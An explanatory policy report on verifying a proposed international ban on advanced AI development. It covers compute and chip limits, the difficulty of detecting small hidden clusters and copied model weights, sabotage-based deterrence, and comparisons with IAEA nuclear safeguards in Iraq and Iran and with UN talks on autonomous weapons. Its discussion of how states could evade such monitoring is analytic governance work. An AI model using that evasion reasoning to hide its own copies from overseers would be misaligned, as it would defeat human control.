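A training run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy about 32,500 H100s for 90 days at 40% utilisation, and intelligence agencies could probably find a site of that size. If sixfold annual progress continued, however, an equally capable model would need about 5,400 chips after one year and about 900 after two, and a site with 900 chips is much easier to hide.

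### Moving the limit or restricting research

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends that regulators update their thresholds and combine them with other measures. For a law like the EU AI Act, this may mean raising the threshold, because Epoch AI expects a fixed threshold to cover more and more models. MIRI's ban would instead need to lower its threshold. The head of the technical body could lower a limit immediately in an emergency, but only for 30 days. After that, the change would need the Executive Council's approval, so either the United States or China could restore the old limit.

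The drafters therefore also want to restrict research that makes general-purpose models more capable or cheaper to train. Limits on chips would not be enough to stop this research. Developers made and tested about two-thirds of recent innovations in AI algorithms with less computing power than 16 H100 chips provide, according to early research that MIRI cites in reply to the objection that member states would cheat.

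Members would therefore have to keep track of researchers. The draft puts the technical staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Inspectors could interview them, monitor where they work and place auditors in organisations that used to do AI research. A MIRI researcher guesses that without the top 500 people, algorithms would improve at about a third of the current rate. If the current rate is sixfold a year, a third of it on a logarithmic scale is about 1.8-fold a year (the cube root of six). The 16-chip limit would then take more than four and a half years to shrink to a single chip, instead of one and a half.

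This would be a considerable gain, but the figure of a third is a gut estimate that assumes people do the research. If AI agents do much of it, watching 500 people will achieve less. MIRI also admits that it has not yet settled on a precise definition of restricted research or a general method for verifying the ban.

Governments could abuse such powers to control scientists and suppress publications. Scher and colleagues accept this but think that a race to superintelligence carries a greater risk of tyranny, because it might leave perhaps one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology. Their answer will not persuade anyone who doubts that superintelligence is close, because that person will see the danger as speculative but the loss of scientific freedom as certain.

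OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed another kind of limit in November 2026. It would be based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Better algorithms reduce the loss, so this limit would cover progress that a limit on computing misses. Kaplan welcomed the exchange of data but pointed out that the measure leaves out the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A developer could stay within the limit and use that stage to make up for the lost capability. Inspectors would also need access to the model to measure its loss, whereas they can sometimes estimate computing from outside a building.

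### Why a running copy is harder to find

Training a model takes far more computing than running it, as Trager and colleagues pointed out. A model that uses 100 billion parameters (its learned numbers) for each token needs about 200 billion operations per token. Sixteen H100s working at only 10% of their maximum speed could produce about 8,000 tokens a second, enough for 160 agents that each write 50 tokens a second. If training the model took 10^25 FLOP, the same 16 chips would have needed 50 years to do it.

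The draft also limits an unregistered cluster to 1,280 gigabytes of memory. That is enough to hold a model with more than a trillion parameters at one byte each. A government with a copied model could therefore do a great deal of work at a site too small to require registration.

Such a site would also produce fewer signs of its activity. Unlike chips that train a model together, copies of a finished model do not need to communicate, so they can run in different buildings or even different cities. Scher and colleagues accept that it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new model than that an existing one is not doing dangerous work. Their draft mostly avoids the second task by allowing existing models. An agreement that permitted only certified systems could not avoid it, because running an older, uncertified model would breach the agreement.

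### What could reveal an undeclared site

The drafters' estimates suggest that large sites are easy to find and small ones very hard. The table gives their target dates for registering clusters of different sizes and their estimates of how long each would take to reach 10^24 FLOP. The power figures assume 700 watts per H100 and leave out cooling and other equipment.

| H100-equivalents | Power for the chips | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Target for registration | Value of satellite images |
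|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 70 megawatts | 3 hours | Day 1 | High |
| 10,000 | 7 megawatts | 28 hours | Day 1 | High |
| 1,000 | 700 kilowatts | 12 days | Day 10 | Some |
| 100 | 70 kilowatts | 4 months | Day 100 | None |
| 16 | 11 kilowatts | 2 years | Year 2 | None |

Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably locate sites with about 10,000 chips. They say it is unclear whether sites with 1,000 chips could be detected, and they expect detection to become quite difficult below 100. Nobody has tested these judgements against a government that was seriously trying to hide a site.

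Chip makers and distributors know who bought large numbers of chips, and inspectors could compare their records with the register. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) also suggests looking for unexplained imports in customs data and asking banks to report unusual purchases. These records have gaps. Scher and colleagues think that smugglers have probably already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, and even the Chinese authorities may not know who now owns some of these chips.

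A site with 100,000 chips needs large transmission lines and gives off a lot of heat, and satellites can detect both. Inspectors could visit any site that uses an unusually large amount of power, including factories such as aluminium smelters, to check that it is not a disguised data centre. Sixteen chips would be harder to find this way, because they use only about as much electricity as a home charger for an electric car.

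Hiding a large project depends on the silence of its builders, technicians and suppliers as well as its researchers. Wasil and colleagues cite an American case in which three informants exposed the misuse of customers' money at Merrill Lynch. The bank paid $415 million to settle the case, and the informants received $83 million in rewards. The draft treaty would protect informants and their families from retaliation and offer them asylum. But a small, carefully chosen staff may be enough to run a copied model, and such a staff is less likely to include an informant.

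When these sources point to a site, the coalition could demand a challenge inspection, with access within 24 hours. Members could face up to 20 of these inspections a year. But the Executive Council must agree unanimously to each one, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory. A veto would be suspicious, but the other side still would not know what was in the building. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an alternative version on the website of a book by MIRI's leaders, avoids this veto by letting a majority of a 15-member council decide. The two governments might find that version harder to accept.

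Several imperfect detection methods can work well together. If five independent methods each had a 30% chance of exposing a site within a year, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 83% (1 − 0.7^5). But real methods are not fully independent, because a government planning a secret site can prepare for all of them at once.

MIRI expects members to find the vast majority of existing chips. One of its researchers guesses that they would miss chips equal to between 10,000 and 500,000 H100s. Anyone who brought together the equivalent of 10,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in just under ten months. With 500,000, it would take less than a week. In practice, many of the missing chips would be scattered and some would be broken, and a site with 10,000 chips is about the size that intelligence services can find. The number should also fall as chips wear out. But if the guess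 is right, enough chips would be missing that members could not treat a register that looked complete as proof that no secret project existed.

After years under a ban, members might also lose track of what hidden chips could achieve. Some critics suggest that the coalition run a closely supervised project with as many chips as a violator might have. MIRI is undecided, because such a project would show what that many chips could do but could itself create a dangerous model.

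### From a request for clarification to military force

If one member suspected another, the draft would provide a series of increasingly severe responses:

1. **Clarification.** The suspected state must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days.
2. **Measures by the Executive Council.** If the Council finds a breach, it can require more monitoring or the surrender of hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend stronger action.
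3. **Outside pressure.** Members can restrict trade, freeze assets, refuse visas and appeal to the UN Security Council.
4. **Protective Actions.** As a last resort, a member can use cyberattacks to disrupt a project, seize chips or destroy them by military force.

A member that took the last step would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and when it would stop. It could not annex territory or try to change the government. Other members would promise not to retaliate against a measured action. The Executive Council would review each action, but a finding of misuse would have to be unanimous, so the United States and China could each block a finding against itself.

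The same measures apply to countries that never joined. Under MIRI's draft, members would first try to persuade them to join by offering access to the coalition's computing and help with the costs of monitoring. Countries that still refused could not buy AI chips or the machines to make them, and members could ban imports of their AI services. A member that wanted to withdraw would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large clusters. If it then tried to build superintelligence, it would face the same Protective Actions as any other non-member.

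The legal basis for attacking a non-member is weak. A treaty generally binds only the states that accept it, and an outsider keeps the protection of the UN Charter, which forbids force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's permission. The drafters rely on self-defence and argue that the danger may require a state to act before an attack. Many governments and lawyers reject so broad a reading of self-defence, particularly when the threat is a training run that may never produce anything dangerous. The drafters say that governments convinced of the danger would act with or without a treaty, and that written conditions might restrain them.

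A reader of MIRI's reply on cheating suggested that a Latin American drug cartel might have the money to buy unused chips and hire unemployed researchers. MIRI answered that the treaty would leave few chips unused, because people could still run existing models on them, and that members would try to stop smuggling and recruitment as they do with terrorist groups. This answer is more convincing for training a new model than for running a stolen one, which would need far fewer chips and experts.

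### Sabotage as an alternative to inspection

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang doubt that states would keep such a treaty. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang then led the data company Scale AI. They argue that armed forces want the capabilities a moratorium would forbid, and that each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret.

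*Superintelligence Strategy* presents the threat of sabotage as a more reliable restraint. If one state seemed about to gain overwhelming power through AI, its rivals would disrupt the project, and expecting this should discourage every state from trying. The idea is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A rival would begin with spying and covert interference and could escalate to open cyberattacks. Physical attacks on data centres would be a last resort and, according to the paper, are probably unnecessary.

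MAIM mainly threatens to make the project fail, whereas the nuclear doctrine threatens punishment after an attack. It needs no agreed FLOP limit, no foreign inspectors and no consent from the state it restrains. It could start at once, while a verification treaty might take years to negotiate.

But a state has to find a project before it can sabotage it. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that governments may misjudge a rival's progress, and so miss a real breakthrough or attack because of a false alarm. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), defend the idea partly by arguing that intelligence agencies have many ways to learn what AI companies are doing. That is plausible for today's companies, which have thousands of employees and enormous data centres, but less so for a small military project.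 If training becomes several times more efficient each year, rivals will also have fewer large sites to watch or disrupt.

Sabotage also works better against training than against a finished model. A damaged power supply can delay a training run for months, but destroying one data centre does not stop a finished model if the developer has copied its weights to other sites. Sabotage could also provoke retaliation, because a government whose data centre loses power may not know whether the attacker wanted to delay a model or was preparing for war. The two most likely opponents have nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree in advance on what each level of sabotage means, and to build large data centres away from cities.

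The two plans overlap more than their supporters suggest. MIRI's treaty keeps sabotage as its last resort, and Hendrycks and colleagues recommend AI-assisted inspections of data centres to reduce misunderstandings. Inspections would matter most to a government whose rival had mistaken an ordinary data centre for a secret AI project. If the government had registered its chips, it could invite inspectors to count them. Under a policy of sabotage alone, it might not learn of the suspicion until the attack.

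## Nuclear safeguards and undeclared sites

A register of AI chips covers only the sites that a government lists. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has faced the same limit since the 1970s, when it began checking the nuclear material of states that had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and promised not to build nuclear weapons. It calls these checks safeguards.

Under nuclear safeguards, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) draws a conclusion each year about whether a state as a whole has kept its nuclear material in peaceful use. It does not certify that reactors are safe. The weaker form of the conclusion covers only the material the state declared. The stronger form covers all nuclear material in the country, so the agency must also have looked for undeclared material. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require its five recognised nuclear powers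 to open all their material to inspection. These include the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, which have therefore never accepted the full system.

### How inspectors count nuclear material

A nuclear plant keeps books, and inspectors compare them with their own measurements. At the end of each period they calculate the material unaccounted for:

opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

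Suppose a plant starts with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 100 kg and ships 120 kg. It should have 480 kg left. If inspectors measure 477 kg, 3 kg is unaccounted for. Someone may have taken it, it may be stuck in the pipes, or the scales may be slightly off.

The IAEA decides which losses matter using the "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount of material from which a state could make one bomb, allowing for waste in manufacture. For uranium, the agency counts only uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises its share from 0.7% in natural uranium to about 4% for most power stations and about 90% for weapons.

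| Material | Significant quantity | Goal for detecting a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month |
| Uranium enriched to 20% or more | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year |

These are planning figures, and a skilled state may need less. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium.

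The deadlines depend on how quickly a state could turn stolen material into bomb parts. According to a paper from the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, the IAEA assumes the worst case, in which the state already has a secret workshop, has practised with substitute materials, and has built and tested the non-nuclear parts. Such a state could turn highly enriched uranium into a bomb component within weeks. The agency may accept longer intervals in a state where it has concluded that there is no undeclared material.

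Measurement error limits what bookkeeping can detect. Suppose a very large plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and the standard error of its annual balance is 1%, or 80 kg. If inspectors set their alarm so that a plant with no missing plutonium triggers it in only one year out of 20, a thief would have to take about 264 kg (3.3 standard errors) before the inspectors had a 95% chance of noticing. That amount equals 33 significant quantities of 8 kg each. At such plants the agency therefore balances the books more often and relies heavily on cameras, seals and sensors.

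### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq belonged to the NPT, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its declared reactors and fuel at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. They reported nothing missing. After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave the agency much wider rights in April 1991. That June, inspectors photographed trucks carrying equipment away from a military site while Iraqi guards fired into the air. The equipment came from calutrons, large electromagnetic machines that the United States had used to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. In September another team found documents on weapon design, and Iraqi officials held the inspectors in a car park for four days.

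Iraq did some of the secret work at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings that inspectors were not entitled to visit routinely. Its declarations were largely correct, in that the listed material was where Iraq said it was, but they were incomplete.

Coe and Vaynman (2019) write in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that Iraq had come very close to a nuclear weapon before the war. Afterwards, while inspectors searched the country, Iraq hid parts of its nuclear programme and most of its biological programme for years. These came to light only because Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family dispute.

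The IAEA could already ask for a special inspection at an undeclared place, but it needed grounds for suspicion, and a government could refuse, as North Korea did in 1993. The agency had to find a more routine way to look for what states had not declared. In a study of safeguards culture, Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) treat the years before 1991 as a separate stage in the system's history.

### The Additional Protocol

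In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model for a second agreement, the Additional Protocol. A state that accepts it must also declare its uranium mines, its manufacture of centrifuge parts, its fuel-cycle research even if it involves no nuclear material, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can ask to see these places on 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already on the site. They can also ask to collect samples anywhere else in the country.

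Inspectors often take samples by wiping a square of cotton across a wall or a machine. Laboratories can find single particles of uranium on the cloth and measure how enriched they are. Although a government can empty a building in a day, it will struggle to remove every particle.

More than 140 states have brought a protocol into force, but joining is voluntary. Saudi Arabia, which has a small nuclear programme, has not signed one. It recently accepted the basic safeguards agreement and has negotiated a further inspection text with the United States as part of a planned nuclear cooperation deal. According to a November 2026 Reuters report carried by the Jerusalem Post, *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps*, the text would let inspectors go anywhere on a covered site with two hours' notice if they were already there, and 24 hours' notice otherwise.

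These are the protocol's notice periods, but the Saudi text applies them only to declared sites. Two hours' warning would give an operator little time to hide that a declared plant was enriching uranium beyond the permitted level. But inspectors would gain no new right to visit an undeclared plant elsewhere, which is the kind Iraq used to cheat. The text does limit enrichment to covered sites, so a hidden plant would be a clear breach if found.

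Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, called the result "very satisfactory" for this kind of agreement, though he said the protocol gives more access. He is also running for UN secretary-general and needs the United States to at least accept his candidacy. The US Congress has not yet approved the wider deal, which does not bar Saudi Arabia from enriching uranium. The Saudi crown prince has said his country will develop nuclear weapons if Iran does.

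### Material that a state may withdraw

The NPT forbids most of its members to build nuclear weapons, but it lets them use nuclear material for other military purposes, such as powering submarines. Paragraph 14 of the standard safeguards agreement therefore allows a state to withdraw material from inspection for such a use. The state must promise not to use the material in a weapon. It must also keep the IAEA informed of the material's total amount and composition, and return it to safeguards when the military use ends. The IAEA has to agree to the arrangement, but it may not ask for classified details or for a say over the military activity.

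American and British submarines run on weapons-grade uranium, and one reactor holds far more than a significant quantity. A state with similar submarines could keep enough material for several bombs where no inspector can measure it, possibly for decades. Canada considered using the clause in the 1980s but dropped its submarine plans. Australia and Brazil have since opened talks with the IAEA about their own plans.

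The clause is still stricter than the military exclusions in AI law, because the state has to report how much nuclear material it has withdrawn from safeguards and must eventually return that material to them.

### Iran from the finding to the Security Council

The Iranian case began with traces of uranium that inspectors found at several sites Iran had not declared. Western officials suspect that the traces come from a secret weapons programme that ended in 2003, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). Iran says its programme has always been peaceful.

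The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a June report to its board of 35 governments, gives most of the dates here. On 12 June 2025 the board found that Iran's failures to cooperate since 2019 amounted to non-compliance. Under the agency's statute, the board then reports the state to the Security Council. It had not done so when Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities on 13 June. The United States joined the bombing on 22 June, and by the end of the month the IAEA had withdrawn its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

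On 28 August, France, Germany and the United Kingdom began the process of restoring earlier UN sanctions on Iran through snapback, a mechanism in the 2015 nuclear deal. PBS reported that they acted because Iran had not entered direct talks with the United States, resumed full cooperation or accounted for its uranium. Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on 9 September on steps for resuming inspections, but the sanctions returned later that month. Iran's president called them "unfair, unjust, and illegal", as Davenport reported in *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* (2025), and Iran stopped carrying out the Cairo agreement.

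Inspectors still had some access. Grossi told the board in November that they had entered almost all the undamaged facilities in Tehran, according to IMNA's *IAEA Confirms Resumption of Nuclear Inspections in Iran*. On 20 November the board passed another resolution demanding information, and that same day Iran declared the Cairo agreement over.

Grossi attended indirect talks between the United States and Iran in Geneva on 17 and 26 February 2026. Two days after the second round, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. In June, 21 board members voted to demand access and full information about the uranium (Liechtenstein, *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation*, 2026).

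The board reported Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. This came almost 15 months after its finding, and after both the sanctions and the bombing. Russia and China voted against, and either can veto new measures in the Council. In 2006, after an earlier referral, the Council ordered Iran to stop certain nuclear work and then passed a series of sanctions. A repeat is unlikely, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

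### Uranium out of sight

Just before the first attacks, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of it. At 60%, the stock contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, a little over ten significant quantities. This matches the usual statement that the stock, if enriched further, would be enough for ten bombs.

Since then the agency has not known how much of the uranium there is or where it is. Inspectors should normally check such material every month, but by mid-November 2026 they had not checked it for 17 months. President Trump said in November 2025 that the United States had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. The agency and Western governments think most of the uranium survived, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must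 allow inspections*. Satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex in Isfahan where Iran had stored some of the uranium.

Iran told the IAEA about the Isfahan Fuel Enrichment Plant in June 2025, and inspectors were due there on the day the bombing started, but they have never seen it. *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Liechtenstein, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the IAEA still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material. An older rule would have let Iran supply the design as late as 180 days before nuclear material arrived. A revised rule requires the design as soon as a state decides to build, but Iran stopped following that rule in February 2021.

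### What enforcement did to access

Najafi, Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, argued in *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement* (2026) that the attacks had made safe access to the bombed sites "materially impossible" and that treaty law excuses a state from what it cannot do. He also said that the agency itself had left for safety reasons and had never reported the diversion of a single gram of nuclear material.

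The safety argument is serious for a collapsed enrichment hall in a country still under attack, but much weaker for the 13 declared facilities that were undamaged in the attacks of June 2025. In 2026 inspectors visited only the Bushehr nuclear power station. In February the agency had even offered to start on the Isfahan plant by examining its design in an office in Tehran. Najafi's point about diversion does not cover the undeclared sites, where the agency had no earlier inventory against which to measure a loss.

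Inspectors' access in Iran had been shrinking before the bombing began. Iran applied the Additional Protocol voluntarily from December 2003 and stopped in February 2006, the month the IAEA's board referred it to the Security Council. It accepted the protocol again under the 2015 nuclear deal in return for sanctions relief. The United States left that deal in 2018, and Iran stopped applying the protocol in February 2021. The IAEA says there can be no credible assurance without the protocol that Iran has no undeclared nuclear material.

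Sanctions thus seem to have helped inspectors when other governments offered to lift them, and to have reduced their access when those governments made no such offer. Military strikes destroyed equipment that inspectors had been monitoring and also ended the monitoring. As a result, governments can no longer use inspections to find out whether Iran is rebuilding. Those that favoured the strikes may still think them worthwhile, because a damaged plant produces less uranium than a working one under inspection.

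A government can also leave the system. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003, tested a bomb in 2006 and expelled the last inspectors in 2009. The IAEA now monitors North Korea's growing enrichment plants mainly by satellite.

### When inspection helps an attacker

In its November exchange with the IAEA, Iran asked for confidentiality. The United States had offered up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear programme, and Iran wanted to be sure that nobody would exploit what the inspectors learned. Iran may have had other motives too, but this fear fits Coe and Vaynman's earlier argument that arms control is rare because the openness that proves a state is keeping a treaty may also show its rivals how to attack it.

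Their model has two states, one of which might arm in secret while the other monitors it. A secret attempt costs k and succeeds in a given period with probability λ. The monitor detects it with probability τ. By keeping the deal the two states share a gain of S, since they avoid an arms race or a war, and a successful cheat gains G compared with being caught. Ignoring a small discount for the future, a deal can deter cheating if

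[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

The left side is the reward the cheat can expect to lose, either because the monitor detects the attempt or because the finished weapon reveals it. The right side is the expected profit from trying. With S = 10, G = 60, k = 1 and λ = 10%, the monitor needs at least a 44% chance of detecting the attempt. If the other state gets better at building the weapon and λ rises to 15%, the monitor needs at least a 76% chance.

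Inspections also show the monitor where the other side keeps its troops, stocks and leaders, so more inspection is no longer always better. Suppose that inspections with more than a 60% chance of detection would reveal so much that the monitor would do better to attack than to keep the deal. An agreement is then possible in the first example but not the second.

Coe and Vaynman's main case is Iraq after 1991. Saddam Hussein's palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, so inspectors needed to enter them, but he also lived there. The office that hid the weapons programmes also handled his personal security. The CIA had placed people on inspection teams while the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him. Iraq obstructed visits mainly at places tied to his security, American officials concluded that it was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. Investigators later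 established that Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996. Coe and Vaynman probably go too far in saying that Iraq would have had no reason to refuse any inspection if inspections had not endangered Saddam. By their own account, Iraq planned to restart the programmes once sanctions ended, which gave it another reason to keep inspectors away from the people who had run them.

Negotiators have sometimes found ways to verify arms limits without intrusive inspections. Between the world wars the great powers limited battleships, which take years to build and which spies could count in the dockyards. They reached no limits on aircraft, because a factory could switch from airliners to bombers and checking would have required inspections that exposed each country's weaknesses. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate a class of mobile missiles after American officials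 gave up the idea of inspections anywhere at any time. The officials instead proposed a sensor at the gate of one missile factory, which would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles.

A neutral inspectorate is another remedy, since it can report only whether a state complies, but the state must still trust it. Iran told the IAEA about the Isfahan plant in the same month that the bombing began. The timing does not show that the declaration prompted the attack, but it would probably discourage a government that is deciding whether to declare a secret site.

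### Daley's application to AI

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies this argument to an imagined agreement between the United States and China. Each country would announce in advance any training run above a set amount of computing and let the other monitor it, but neither would have to stop training. Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, thinks the two might accept this if both feared being surprised by the other more than they valued a short lead. A country that expected its lead to become permanent would have no reason to announce its training runs.

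Daley draws on *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023), a study of how technology with both civilian and military uses affects cooperation between states. Missile silos are large, fixed and easy to identify, whereas a fermenter may make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. A big AI data centre has features of both. Outsiders can see the building and its power supply, but the chips inside may serve a chatbot and an intelligence agency on the same day. An inspector who checks the size of a training run could also learn how fast the country can bring chips together and which sites its military depends on.

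Better monitoring does not necessarily help. AI can find a forbidden run in large amounts of data, but it can also work out a laboratory's schedule from records that looked harmless when they were released. A state that fears this releases less. Its rival, knowing less, then asks for more, and politicians who dislike the agreement can cite every remaining doubt as proof that nobody can verify it. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a complete nuclear test ban, and the United States wanted seven. No seismologist could have said which number was right. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests, which were the kind that would have needed inspections.

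Daley's main remedy is filterability, his term for requiring that equipment release only the answer to the treaty's question and that the inspected state be able to check what the other side collected and kept. The sensor at the missile factory did something similar for a single yes-or-no question. The sealed rooms and cryptographic proofs proposed for data centres have the same purpose, but Daley concedes that nobody knows whether they would work against a determined state. He also wants experts from both countries to test the equipment together before negotiating positions become fixed. Such work took two decades for the nuclear test ban, which he considers far too slow for AI.

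### Where uranium and model weights differ

Large data centres are the part of AI most like the nuclear case, and they are easier to find than some nuclear plants. A centrifuge plant that makes enough uranium for a bomb each year may need only about 100 kilowatts of power and can fit under a mountain. A site with 100,000 AI chips needs about 700 times as much power for the chips alone. MIRI's draft treaty would track chips from the factory, which resembles nuclear material accounting because a chip moved to one building will be missing from another.

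The comparison fails for a model's weights because nuclear accounting detects removal by measuring what is left. Taking 25 kg of uranium from a store leaves 25 kg less in it, but copying a model leaves the original file intact, with the same digital fingerprint, and the copy works just as well. Inspectors could check the certified file every day without detecting that it had been copied.

Copying a model also leaves nothing like the particles that nuclear inspectors wipe from walls. In Iran, inspectors found uranium traces many years after 2003, when Western officials think the weapons work ended. A computer may keep a log of a copied file, but its owner can wipe or destroy the machine, and no sample from the room would then show which model had run there.

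AI models also leave much less time to respond than nuclear material does. The IAEA can aim for monthly checks because a state needs weeks to turn highly enriched uranium into bomb parts. A model with a trillion parameters can fit into about a terabyte. Someone can send it to another city in just over 13 minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection and use it immediately if suitable chips are there. Monitoring therefore has to detect a forbidden model during training, as Daley points out, because detecting it after someone has copied it is too late to give warning.

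Iran's missing uranium is a fixed amount, and a kilogram stored in one tunnel cannot also be in another. But someone with one hidden copy of an AI model can make as many more copies as they have storage for.

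## Weapons and other military AI

A defence ministry that hides a copy of an AI model may not be breaking any rule on AI, because the main laws and treaties exclude military systems.

### What the exclusions say

The EU AI Act does not apply to systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whoever operates them. A private company that builds target-recognition software for the German army therefore needs no conformity assessment for it. If the company also sells the software to the police, that version has to comply, because the exclusion covers only systems used exclusively for the listed purposes. The exclusion exists partly because the EU's treaties leave national security to each member state. In practice, the government that runs a system is also the first to decide whether it serves national security.

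The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, has a convention on AI that entirely excludes "matters relating to national defence". A party also "shall not be required to apply" the convention to its national security activities, but those activities must still respect international law, including human rights law. For example, an intelligence agency that uses AI to sort intercepted messages is bound by its state's existing human rights duties, but not by the convention's rules on AI.

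The convention opened for signature in September 2024, and the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU signed on the first day. Signing does not oblige a government to implement the convention. It takes effect about three months after five signatories ratify it, at least three of them Council of Europe members. It does not provide for certification, and parties report on their own measures to a conference of the other parties.

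Unlike the nuclear safeguards clause on submarine fuel, neither text obliges a state to disclose how much it has excluded.

### States reviewing their own weapons

Military systems are still subject to international humanitarian law, the body of rules on how states may fight. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires each party that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. More than 170 states are parties to the protocol. The United States, India, Israel and Türkiye are not, though the US has reviewed its weapons under its own policy since the 1970s.

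Suppose an army wants to buy a drone that circles over an area, recognises armoured vehicles and dives into them. Its reviewers ask whether a treaty bans this type of weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether soldiers can direct it at military targets and limit its effects. The answer to the last question depends on test results. Software that reliably distinguishes tanks from tractors in a desert may confuse them in snow, so the reviewers might approve the drone for desert use only, much as a driverless car's approval covers only certain roads and weather.

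Article 36 is the closest thing to a certificate in this field, but it gives other countries very little assurance. Each state reviews its own weapons, and the article does not require it to publish the result or show that a review took place. Other countries cannot tell whether a review was careful or perfunctory, and no international body can overturn its result.

### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

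The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) deals with weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers in separate protocols. Its 128 parties have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years. They decide by consensus, which in practice gives each a veto.

From 2024 to 2026 a group of government experts, chaired by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, worked on a draft text. The version of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), would ban the use of autonomous weapons whose effects soldiers cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. To ensure "context-appropriate human judgement and control", it would have states limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks, and make sure that a weapon cannot significantly change its own mission without human intervention.

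The draft has no provision for verification, so one state could not inspect another's weapons or demand to see its reviews of them. States should review their own weapons and may voluntarily share their practices, subject to military and commercial secrecy. They must also have internal procedures for investigating incidents.

A July 2026 draft still required autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026). On 4 September, the last day of the group's talks, American and Russian diplomats had several safeguards removed. *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026) is a Xinhua dispatch on an investigation by The Washington Post. The removed safeguards it lists include the requirements for predictable and reliable operation, the duty to consider ethics, and human review of targets chosen by AI before a strike.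 The meeting was closed, and each of the two countries brought about ten lawyers, almost twice as many people as other delegations had. Smaller delegations could not keep up with the changes.

Reliability mattered most for any future certificate, because testers can measure how often a weapon strikes the wrong object. The remaining requirement of "control and human judgment" is much harder to test. Türkiye stated that this requirement does not create a new legal standard or mandate constant direct control, according to a United Nations transcript.

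The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting later that month, records how governments judged the result. In den Bosch called it monumental. His detailed summary of the agreed text mentioned no inspection or verification measure. Austria complained that important paragraphs had been deleted at the last minute. Russia said each state should decide for itself how to exercise human control, which would leave an inspector without a common standard.

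The CCW's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. A clear majority of states wanted to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law was enough.

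*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how, over the last two days, the majority gave up a "framework protocol", then a protocol, and then a presumption that the result would be a protocol. At about two in the morning on Saturday 21 November, the draft still provided for negotiating an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the draft no longer included the prohibitions.

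The expert group now has until the end of 2028 to draw up an instrument by consensus. The parties will decide only afterwards whether it will be binding. Switzerland, which presided, called this a significant step forward, while the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate.

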